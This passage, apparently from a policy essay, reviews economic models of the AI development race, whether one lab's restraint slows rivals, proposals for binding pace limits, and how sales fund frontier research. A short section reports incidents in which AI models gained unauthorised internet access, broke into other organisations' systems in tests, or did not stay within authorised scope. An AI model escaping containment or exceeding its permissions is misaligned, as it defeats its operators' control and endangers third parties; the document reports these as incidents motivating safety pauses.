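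| Three labs racing for the prize | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Prize kept, each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No reward for speed, labs choose separately | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 37 months in the second row come from putting 3.1% into the arrival formula, and the other figures are Gan's. The second row removes the hazard externality but keeps the prize, while the third removes the prize's reward for speed but keeps the externality. Either change would slow the labs enormously, because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it adds gives three times the weight to every private reason to hurry, including its hope of the prize.

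For the same reason, the prize's share of the added risk depends on whether the reward for speed is removed before or after the labs start counting all the hazard they add. Moving from racing to the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the reward first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. Removing it second lowers the chance from 33% to 6%, which accounts for 27 points, or 39%. The average of the two orders is 65%.

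### How far to trust these numbers

Gan describes his figures as a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put 50% of their compute into research, and chooses κ so that the model produces that share. He finds that impatience and the hazard externality are too weak to explain the assumed speed and attributes the rest to the prize, so his result is not independent evidence that the prize makes labs race this fast.

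Other motives could account for some of that remainder. A lab that raced for scientific fame, or because it feared what a rival would do with AGI, would behave as if κ were high even if it stood to make no money. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had such motives before they had much to sell. So the 91% is better read as the effect of everything a lab gains by being ahead, and the model cannot separate the commercial part from the rest.

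The result also depends on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the prize's part of the gap falls to 69% in one order and 20% in the other, with an average of 44%. Below about 12%, the prize cannot explain the assumed racing speed, because labs would go faster than that even without one. At a 10% risk, for example, a month of delay at the racing speed is worth 0.63%, less than the 0.75% that labs would demand with no prize. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5% to 10%. He reasonably argues that the figure for a rapid, full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. But readers who accept the survey medians cannot use this model to blame the race on the prize.

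Impatience also raises the risk. Gan assumes a discount rate of only 3% a year. At 12% a year, or 1% a month, three labs with no prize to win would have a hurdle of 3%. That is slightly above the hurdle in the table's second row, so the chance of catastrophe would be a little over 33% instead of 12%. Investors might be that impatient for a return, and so might a scientist who hopes to cure diseases.

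The conclusion is less sensitive to the length of the final stretch. If the stretch takes 36 months at full speed, removing the prize still closes 65 points of the 71-point gap between racing and a common rule. For stretches shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed racing share. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 instead, the labs race even harder, putting 95% of their compute into research.

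The model's most important limit for the argument about commerce is that it leaves today's sales out of the labs' payoff. A lab in the model cares about what it will be worth at the end, so a ban on selling current models would not change its calculation. With no reward for speed, labs would give almost 95% of their compute to customers. The model therefore shows the effect of removing the final prize, but not the effect of selling less today.

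Making the whole industry less valuable would not help either. If a government halved both the prize and the basic value of every lab, π would still be 0.5 and the race would go on as before, because each lab's potential gains and losses would both be halved. Reducing the prize relative to what the other labs keep would slow the race. If the prize were worth only as much as a surviving lab, instead of three times as much, research would fall from 50% to about 8% of compute and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. A rule that made the winner share its profits with its rivals would therefore slow this race more than a tax that fell on all of them equally.

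Gan also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, whatever the labs do. But investors buy the chips because they expect the prize, so removing it might slow the growth of compute and delay arrival by much more than Gan calculates. On his assumption, the sort of delay that Hassabis says he would have preferred is practically impossible, because a lab would have to cut research to about a five-millionth of its compute to arrive ten years later. The evidence on spending suggests that commerce matters most as a source of money, but Gan's model keeps funding fixed and tests only how the prize affects labs' motives.

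### Two remedies that leave the prize in place

In Gan's model, publishing research slows the race as much as a common rule does. If every lab released its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, and each would bear the full danger it created. This result supports the academic ideal of open science but contradicts the usual expectation, shared by Stanford HAI's staff, that openness accelerates innovation. It differs because Gan assumes that research has no reward except earlier arrival. He also leaves out foreign competitors, who could use the findings without joining the arrangement, and he accepts that delayed or partial publication would restore some of the competition.

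Safety audits would reduce the risk of catastrophe less without a common rule on speed. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if such audits raised the share of compute each lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would move all the remaining 75% into capability research, because better safety makes a month of delay less valuable. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under the same safety effort and a common rule on speed.

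### When rivals can hold back without a rule

Gan's labs each choose one research share at the start and keep to it, whereas real companies watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge has reached. Above that level, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time, and the danger generally grows with the gap.

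Profits arrive continuously, so current sales count here. A firm's profit rises at a rate α as its own capability grows and falls at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, which they compare with two thresholds:

- Below (1−g)(α−β), racing is an equilibrium, and permanent restraint by firms that start level is not.
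- Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
- Above (1−g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The first threshold is the extra profit growth that two equally advanced firms gain by racing together instead of keeping pace with safety. If the hazard is below this threshold, both firms are better off racing. The second threshold adds the profit a firm takes from its rival by pulling ahead. The thresholds differ by (1−g)β, so the range of hazards at which firms can be stuck in a race they both dislike depends on how much each firm's progress hurts the other.

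In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the discount rate is 3. The thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. Two firms that keep pace with safety forever each earn 0.40 times their initial rate of profit, compared with 0.345 if both race. But a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races earns 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing. Both firms do better if both slow down, but neither should slow down unless it expects the other to follow.

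Such an expectation can sustain itself, because neither firm gains by breaking away first if each keeps pace for as long as the other does and races forever once the other breaks away. This requires the firms to see each other's progress, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks away build a bigger lead before the other reacts, and at intermediate hazards restraint can survive only if the delay is short enough. Less deployment could therefore make a race harder to stop if companies kept building models in private and had no other way to check on each other.

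Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps, mainly because their models differ in timing. In Armstrong's model, teams choose only once, so knowing about a rival can only affect how many corners they cut. When firms can respond later, they can also use that knowledge to punish a rival that speeds up, and the prospect of punishment may keep both of them slow.

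In both 2026 models, a disaster would end the firms' future earnings, so those earnings are a reason for caution as well as speed. This weakens the case against profit. A tax that took half of all profits would leave both of Fudenberg and Koh's thresholds unchanged, but the thresholds do depend on how steeply profits rise with capability. If the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the safe level, halving both α and β in the example would lower the thresholds to 0.25 and 0.5, and unconditional racing would no longer be an equilibrium. A market in which the best AI model earned only slightly more than the second best would have this effect, even if total sales were large.

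*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. The first to deploy gains a larger market share, which can make both release too early. Sometimes each firm releases early out of fear of missing out, though it would wait if it expected its rival to wait. Competition can also make firms release too late, because each would like its rival to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. This second result depends on the assumption that firms can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, which is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but much less so for a system that escapes its operators' control.

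### Competition that makes products safer

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers ordinary accidents and reaches a more favourable view of competition. In the model, one developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency is fined or loses reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can reduce such accidents by training the model on more safety data.

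In Tsoy's model, competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals, and it ignores their losses when it decides how much to spend on safety. Labs in Gan's model also ignore their rivals' losses, but they win business by arriving early, so ignoring those losses speeds up research.

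Even here, more competition does not always mean more safety. With more agencies, each earns less and has less reason to invest in safety. The developer, which in practice is the company building frontier models, may also spend too little on safety, because it bargains over its fees and cannot collect the full value of a safer model from the agencies that benefit.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk, so it does not contradict Gan's work or Trout's expectation that competing developers will neglect rare disasters. Taking commerce out of AI might therefore reduce the pressure on developers to fix everyday faults, but it might also lead them to focus more on rare disasters if the commercial prize had been distracting them.

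### Is the race a prisoners' dilemma?

Many people share Hassabis's view that the race is a prisoners' dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, rejects that label. It begins with a question students often ask about superintelligence, "Why are we still building this?", and the usual answer, that the developers are in an arms race.

Gan's model comes close to a prisoners' dilemma. If all three labs promised to keep to the coordinated research share, each would gain by breaking the promise, so a voluntary pledge would not last. If only one lab kept it, the risk would fall by about a quarter as much as under a common rule. Fudenberg and Koh's model is not a prisoners' dilemma in any of its three hazard ranges. At low hazards both firms prefer to race, so there is no dilemma between them, although the public may bear a risk it never accepted. At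 high hazards, unconditional racing is not worthwhile. In the middle range the firms face an assurance game, in which each is willing to be careful if it trusts the other to be careful too.

A small change to the scores in the earlier example turns one game into the other. A developer that raced against a careful rival scored 4, while two careful developers scored 3 each. If racing alone scored 2.5 instead, a developer would do better to stay careful when its rival was careful, but would still race if its rival did. Which game applies therefore depends largely on how much a developer gains by racing alone. It gains less if its rival soon notices and speeds up, or if racing significantly increases the danger it faces itself.

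*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason to think the gain is small. The faster the leader moves, the less time AI systems at each level of ability have to work on safety before stronger ones replace them. That makes it less likely that the leader can use its systems to solve the safety problems in time, as supporters of racing often hope. Much safety research is also meant to show when a model is becoming too dangerous to develop further, and a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop has little use for that knowledge.

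If the race is an assurance game, reducing the commercial prize might help even if some of it remained, because the reward for racing alone only has to fall below the reward for shared caution. The companies would still need to trust each other, because they would still score 2 each instead of 3 if both went fast. In a prisoners' dilemma, a small cut would still leave each company with a reason to go fast whatever the other did. Only a binding rule or a much smaller prize would change their behaviour.

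## If one developer holds back its products, do its rivals slow down?

A developer that slows down changes its rivals' incentives in two opposite ways. They have less to fear from it, so they can take more care. But they are also closer to winning, which may make each extra month of lead worth more to them. Economic models give different results on which effect is stronger. These models also treat restraint as slower research, whereas in most real cases a company finished an AI model and kept it from the public. Rivals may react quite differently to a withheld model than to slower research.

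### What the models predict

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the most hopeful result. In their model, if one company convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off, according to UChicago Harris. The commitment has to be convincing because a company that may soon speed up again is still a threat. Real developers find it hard to make such a commitment. Anthropic once promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but later made the promise depend on its lead over competitors.

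In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down or speed up depends on the number of labs, N, and on the size of the prize, Π, relative to B, the basic value of a lab that survives without winning. When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times B, and with four labs, only if it is worth more than eight times B.

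When one lab slows down, it can give its rivals both a reason to speed up and a reason to be more careful. An extra month of lead changes a lab's chance of winning most when that chance is near one half. If one of three evenly matched labs slows down, each of the others moves from a one-in-three chance towards one in two, so each gains more from speed than before. But a lab that is more likely to win also has more to lose in a disaster, especially if the prize is large, so it becomes more careful. With only two evenly matched labs, each starts at one half, so a small slowdown by one barely changes what the other gains from speed, and only the extra caution remains.

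Gan's main example has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times B, so the other two labs don't respond when one holds back slightly. He also calculates what happens when one lab holds back much more, and compares this with a rule that sets the same research share for all three. With no restraint, each lab puts 50% of its compute into research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe, one lab restrained | Chance of catastrophe, common rule | Part of the common rule's gain |
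|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, one lab all but stops its research and its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. By Gan's formulas, this delays the rivals by only about two months. The restrained lab finishes about four years after them, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. Roughly four fifths of the reduction in cumulative hazard comes from the danger this lab no longer creates, and the rest from the rivals' response. A common rule that delayed all three labs by at most 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe further, to 47%.

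*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that pauses alone may sacrifice its lead and years of effort without making anyone safer. Hassabis similarly thinks a lone pause is no use. Gan's figures are more encouraging, since a fall in the danger from 75% to 57% would be well worth having. But he assumes that each lab creates a third of the danger, so most of that third disappears when one lab stops. In practice, the lab's researchers, investors and customers might move to its rivals and help them go faster.

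A leader may be able to wait for a while without losing its place. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and adds that the rival would need about a year to catch a leader that had halted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also gives a lone leader 12 months before a follower overtakes it, but this is not independent confirmation, because the paper fits its model to a 12-month catch-up time. American companies have far less time than countries, since the lead among their models changes about every seven weeks.

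Firms may also find it easier to hold back if they start early. Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which two equally advanced firms both pause if their capabilities are not too far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, and both race if they are. This is probably because a pause has to last until safety knowledge catches up, so firms further ahead of it would have to wait longer.

### A race between paid volunteers

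In the models, developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in a simple race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each person played a company racing one competitor to develop a technology, for a fixed £2 and a bonus of up to £5.

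In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. The safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and the unsafe choice by 1.5. The unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 against a safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

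Only a winner who had chosen the unsafe option risked a setback, which meant losing all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen that option, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen the unsafe option half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, but the data did not support them. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its members seem to have chosen the unsafe option somewhat more often, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

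The findings behind the paper's title are exploratory: the researchers looked for them after their registered predictions had failed. The clearest finding is that players tended to copy their rivals. If the other player had chosen the unsafe option in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing it were about 2.4 times as high. In the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, this link is weaker and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

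The evidence linking falling behind to unsafe choices is weaker. After rounds in which both players chose safely, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice, so players who were behind took more risks. But this result is barely significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out what people did in the first round. When the researchers estimated a single effect of race position for all situations, players who were ahead chose the unsafe option slightly more often, if anything, perhaps because earlier unsafe choices had put them ahead.

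The finding that players copy their rivals is more useful to a developer thinking of slowing down, because it suggests that caution can spread as well as recklessness. Fernández Domingos and Han explored this further with a simulation in which successful strategies become more common. When the maximum risk was 90%, the most successful strategy was to start safely and then copy the rival. At 60% it was to start unsafely and then copy the rival, and at 10% it was to choose the unsafe option every time. Starting safely was therefore the best strategy only when the unsafe option was very dangerous to the player who chose it. An AI developer passes much of its risk on to others, so it may be closer to the players with a 10% risk.

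The experiment cannot show how much competition contributed to the unsafe choices, because every player had a rival and a prize to win. It also lasted about nine rounds, with a few pounds at stake. It is modest evidence that people respond to what a competitor does, but we can infer little from it about how a company with investors and a board would respond.

### What happened when companies held back

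Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each held back a model or a training run. In 2022 Google kept its PaLM language model from the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months after PaLM was ready, and Google followed with Bard four months later. Google's restraint did not visibly slow OpenAI, and it left the chatbot market empty, which made it easier for a newcomer to take.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that his company also delayed its first version of Claude, by roughly six months, because it was unsure how safe such a new technology was. Claude came out in March 2023, so OpenAI launched ChatGPT during the delay. OpenAI had little reason to respond to Anthropic's caution, since Anthropic had no product on the market and few outsiders can have known what it was holding back. The delay may still have done some good, since the rush that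 followed ChatGPT might have begun a few months earlier if Anthropic had released Claude first.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to selected organisations. By June the model had two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In September, OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement for its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). OpenAI and Google may have followed Anthropic's example, or their models may have become dangerous enough that they would have restricted access anyway. Either way, they restricted models they had already built, which is a much smaller sacrifice than not building them.

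OpenAI went further that year and paused some of its training. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped part of its latest models' reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for less than two weeks. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

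OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, while OpenAI was still dealing with the escape. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a polemical account of the debate.

A rival's later release does not prove that restraint failed. Anthropic must have trained Opus 5.5 before OpenAI's September pause began, so its launch is not evidence of how Anthropic responded. Even a large response could be hard to see. In Gan's model, rivals that cut their research from 50% to 35% of compute finish only two months later than they otherwise would, a delay nobody could detect from release dates alone. Judging whether restraint worked requires knowing what rivals had planned to do without it, and they rarely publish such plans.

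It is just as hard to prove that restraint worked. In August 2026 it looked for a while as if pauses were spreading. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the frontier to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, at about the same time as OpenAI. But both companies had recently found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so they may have paused because of these similar accidents rather than because one was following the other.

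In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Anthropic and Google both announced new models within about two weeks. Meta was not among the leading developers at the time, so its delay gave them little reason to wait.

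Anthropic's next delay came closer to what the economists model, because it affected research as well as products. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. According to Freedom Bunker, the company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

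Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the lost time. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded within hours by proposing limits on superintelligence, but their statement did not include a matching delay. Any effect on rivals' research would take months to appear.

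Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, in a sale that raised $81.3 billion. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of the same article, reports that the shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement. The rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, because the shares also joined a major stock index and received a favourable rating from a broker that day. Still, it suggests that a short, well-explained pause need not frighten investors. A longer one might, because it could reduce revenue in the second half of 2027.

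### Attempts to bind every developer

The employees who signed the July 2026 joint letter "Pacing the Frontier" thought that no company could slow down alone. Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do without anyone else's agreement.

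In response, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. This is the clearest case of one developer's restraint spreading to another, but the only measure that spread was one that takes a company little time. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) warns in its headline that putting the agreement into practice is harder.

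Money is one reason. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone had signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments must keep paying for chips while it waits, and the paper concludes that its investors will not let it slow down. Reed Albergotti of Semafor, quoted by UA.News, thinks companies could instead have a commercial interest in a slowdown that bound everyone, because each new model costs far more than the last and slowing down would save them billions and bring profits closer. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia opposes a slowdown, and his company would get fewer orders if fewer new models were built.

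These interests help explain why executives whose companies are racing also ask for rules. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such appeals need not come from public spirit, because rules that bind every firm relieve each one of the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. Such rules may still make the public safer, even if companies want them for selfish reasons.

Siegler notes that other AI leaders have endorsed Hassabis's proposal for a standards body. Every company would face the same wait of up to 30 days before releasing a model, so none would lose customers by having its model checked. But companies could keep training during the tests, so the body would do little to slow research unless it gained further powers.

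The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets no limit on speed either. It asks each company for internal controls to monitor its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. It sets no penalties. It says the steps might one day become law, but Gan points out that even then each developer could go as fast as it liked.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes several options the AI Futures Project has listed for limiting the speed of AI development. One is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, during which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. Another would keep the newest models out of AI research for a period, such as nine months. The project also gives the example of capping each company's risk at 1% a month. Under the first option, companies would slow down by selling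 more AI, the opposite of what critics of commerce usually recommend.

In his second essay, which accompanied the November delay, Amodei asked Congress for a rule of this kind. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep AI systems from speeding up their own development faster than people could study them.

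Altman and Brockman proposed a ceiling on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which developers could raise in stages as they proved their safeguards. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their scores are hard to compare. This is a serious weakness, because rivals cannot trust each other to obey a limit they have no common way to measure. OpenAI also did not say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, whereas Amodei wants an agency that can block dangerous models.

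Critics see a danger in that power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, wrote that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials in charge of it, according to Freedom Bunker. He also thinks large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep newcomers out. In UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies to such worries that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, while the argument about AI is happening in public before a wary audience. His point is fair for now, but public attention may not last as long as the agency would.

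Rules in one country also don't bind foreign developers. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and that the stronger kinds of global agreement are unlikely. *Who Can Say No?* points out in reply that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites in 1987, when they had little reason to trust one another.

Companies that tried to slow down together without a law would also run into antitrust rules. A court might treat the agreement as a cartel, because competitors would be jointly withholding better products from their customers. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring, which says that even the regular meetings on safety standards that the Accord provides for may raise antitrust concerns.

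Gan replies that American law leaves room for some cooperation. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the Justice Department applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint ventures and to the development of standards, weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. He would distinguish safety standards and limits on research from agreements on prices or output, though he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. The distinction is imperfect, because a limit on research delays better products even if the chips it frees serve customers in the meantime.

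A law limiting the pace of AI development would largely avoid the problem, since companies would not be conspiring by obeying it. Congress would have to pass it, and President Trump was sceptical when the companies called for a slowdown in September.

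## Does selling less AI slow the research behind it?

A law that limited AI sales instead of research could increase research at first, although critics of commerce often assume that it would have much the same effect as limiting research. If customers bought less, a developer would have less money for new chips but more of its existing ones free for research. It could reassign those chips much sooner than it could change the number it had ordered.

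### Who pays for frontier research

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before it sells shares to the public. The filing gave outsiders their first full view of the company's finances, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion. *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express) explains that $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge that arose because the company's valuation went up. The operating loss excludes that charge, which has little to do with running the business, so it is a better guide to who pays for the work.

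| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of operating costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | 7% |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, and the 2025 loss includes $1.5 billion for a legal settlement. In 2024 investors paid for almost nine tenths of Anthropic's work, so lower sales would have mattered mainly by discouraging those investors. By 2026 customers were paying for nearly all of it.

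OpenAI relied more on investors in 2025. Its audited accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified, show revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Customers therefore covered about 38% of its costs. Sales have grown quickly since. In *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), Axios cited unnamed sources who put the yearly rate at several times the 2025 figure.

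Google can pay for AI research out of its advertising profits. SiliconANGLE reported in July 2026 that Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion for the year. Tom's Hardware put planned spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion. That total predates increases by Alphabet and Amazon, and it includes data centres that serve other businesses. A limit on AI sales would therefore hurt Anthropic and OpenAI much more than Google, and could leave Google with a larger share of frontier research.

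Sales also help a company raise money. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) cites a Reuters report that some investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after it disclosed some financial details. Investors were selling AI shares generally at the time, so the disclosure may not have been the only cause. But a company forced by law to sell less would find it harder to raise money than one whose sales had grown fourteenfold in a year.

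China's experience suggests that research depends less on revenue than these figures imply. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Yet their models are only months behind the American frontier. This is partly because followers can learn from the leaders' products, so the whole field might not advance as cheaply if the leaders' revenues were as low as the Chinese firms'.

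### How much of the compute customers use

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) collects estimates of how developers divide their compute. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025. OpenAI's 2025 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which covers five of the leading developers. Anthropic put about 60% into research and development in 2025.

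Anthropic's accounts also show that paying customers used at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, the company's own use and free users. Nobody outside the company can separate these uses, because Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If paying customers accounted for at most 27% of that, serving them took no more than about $2.4 billion of compute. They paid $16.3 billion, more than six times as much. Some of that money pays salaries and other costs, but enough remains to buy far more compute than the customers use, so over several years sales probably speed up Anthropic's research.

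Over a few months, an AI company may be unable to get more chips even if it has the money. Anthropic says customers have usually wanted more compute than it had. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, says Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs. Gan infers that Anthropic already turns away some paying work to keep chips for research. While chips are scarce, researchers gain from every chip that stops serving customers.

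### A worked example

Gan's model of the final stretch of AI development can be used to compare the two effects. In the model, the stretch takes 18 months when research gets 50% of compute, safety 5% and customers 45%. If the customers' share falls to 20%, research gets the difference, and the total supply of compute stays the same, then research has 75% and the stretch shortens to 15.8 months by his arrival formula.

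This modest gain disappears altogether if the loss of sales also reduces total compute by a third at every date, since 75% of two thirds is one half, the amount of research compute the lab started with. A slower build-up of chips would also cancel it:

| Customers' share | Research share | Total compute | Months to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 50% | Doubles every 6 months | 18.0 |
| 20% | 75% | Doubles every 6 months | 15.8 |
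| 20% | 75% | A third lower at every date | 18.0 |
| 20% | 75% | Doubles every 9 months | 17.9 |
| 20% | 75% | Stops growing | 25.8 |

The 18 months in the first row is Gan's own figure. The other figures come from arithmetic on his illustrative model and are not forecasts. The last three rows also change the model's assumption that the supply of compute stays fixed whatever the lab sells.

Whether a real company would lose a third of its compute depends on how much of its budget comes from customers. Cutting the share of compute that serves them from 45% to 20% is a 56% reduction. Suppose revenue also falls by 56%, investors contribute no more than before, and the company cuts all its spending by the same proportion. A company in Anthropic's position in 2026 would lose more than half its compute, so its research would slow down. One in OpenAI's position in 2025 would lose only about a fifth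 and would finish its research in about 17.1 months, slightly sooner than before.

Anthropic's researchers would also gain less from ending sales than the example suggests, because paying customers use at most 27% of the company's compute. If another 5% goes to safety and the remaining 68% to research, and the final stretch takes 18 months with that split, ending all sales would shorten it to 16.2 months at best. Losing 28% of total compute would cancel that gain.

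### Why a fall in sales might speed up research at first

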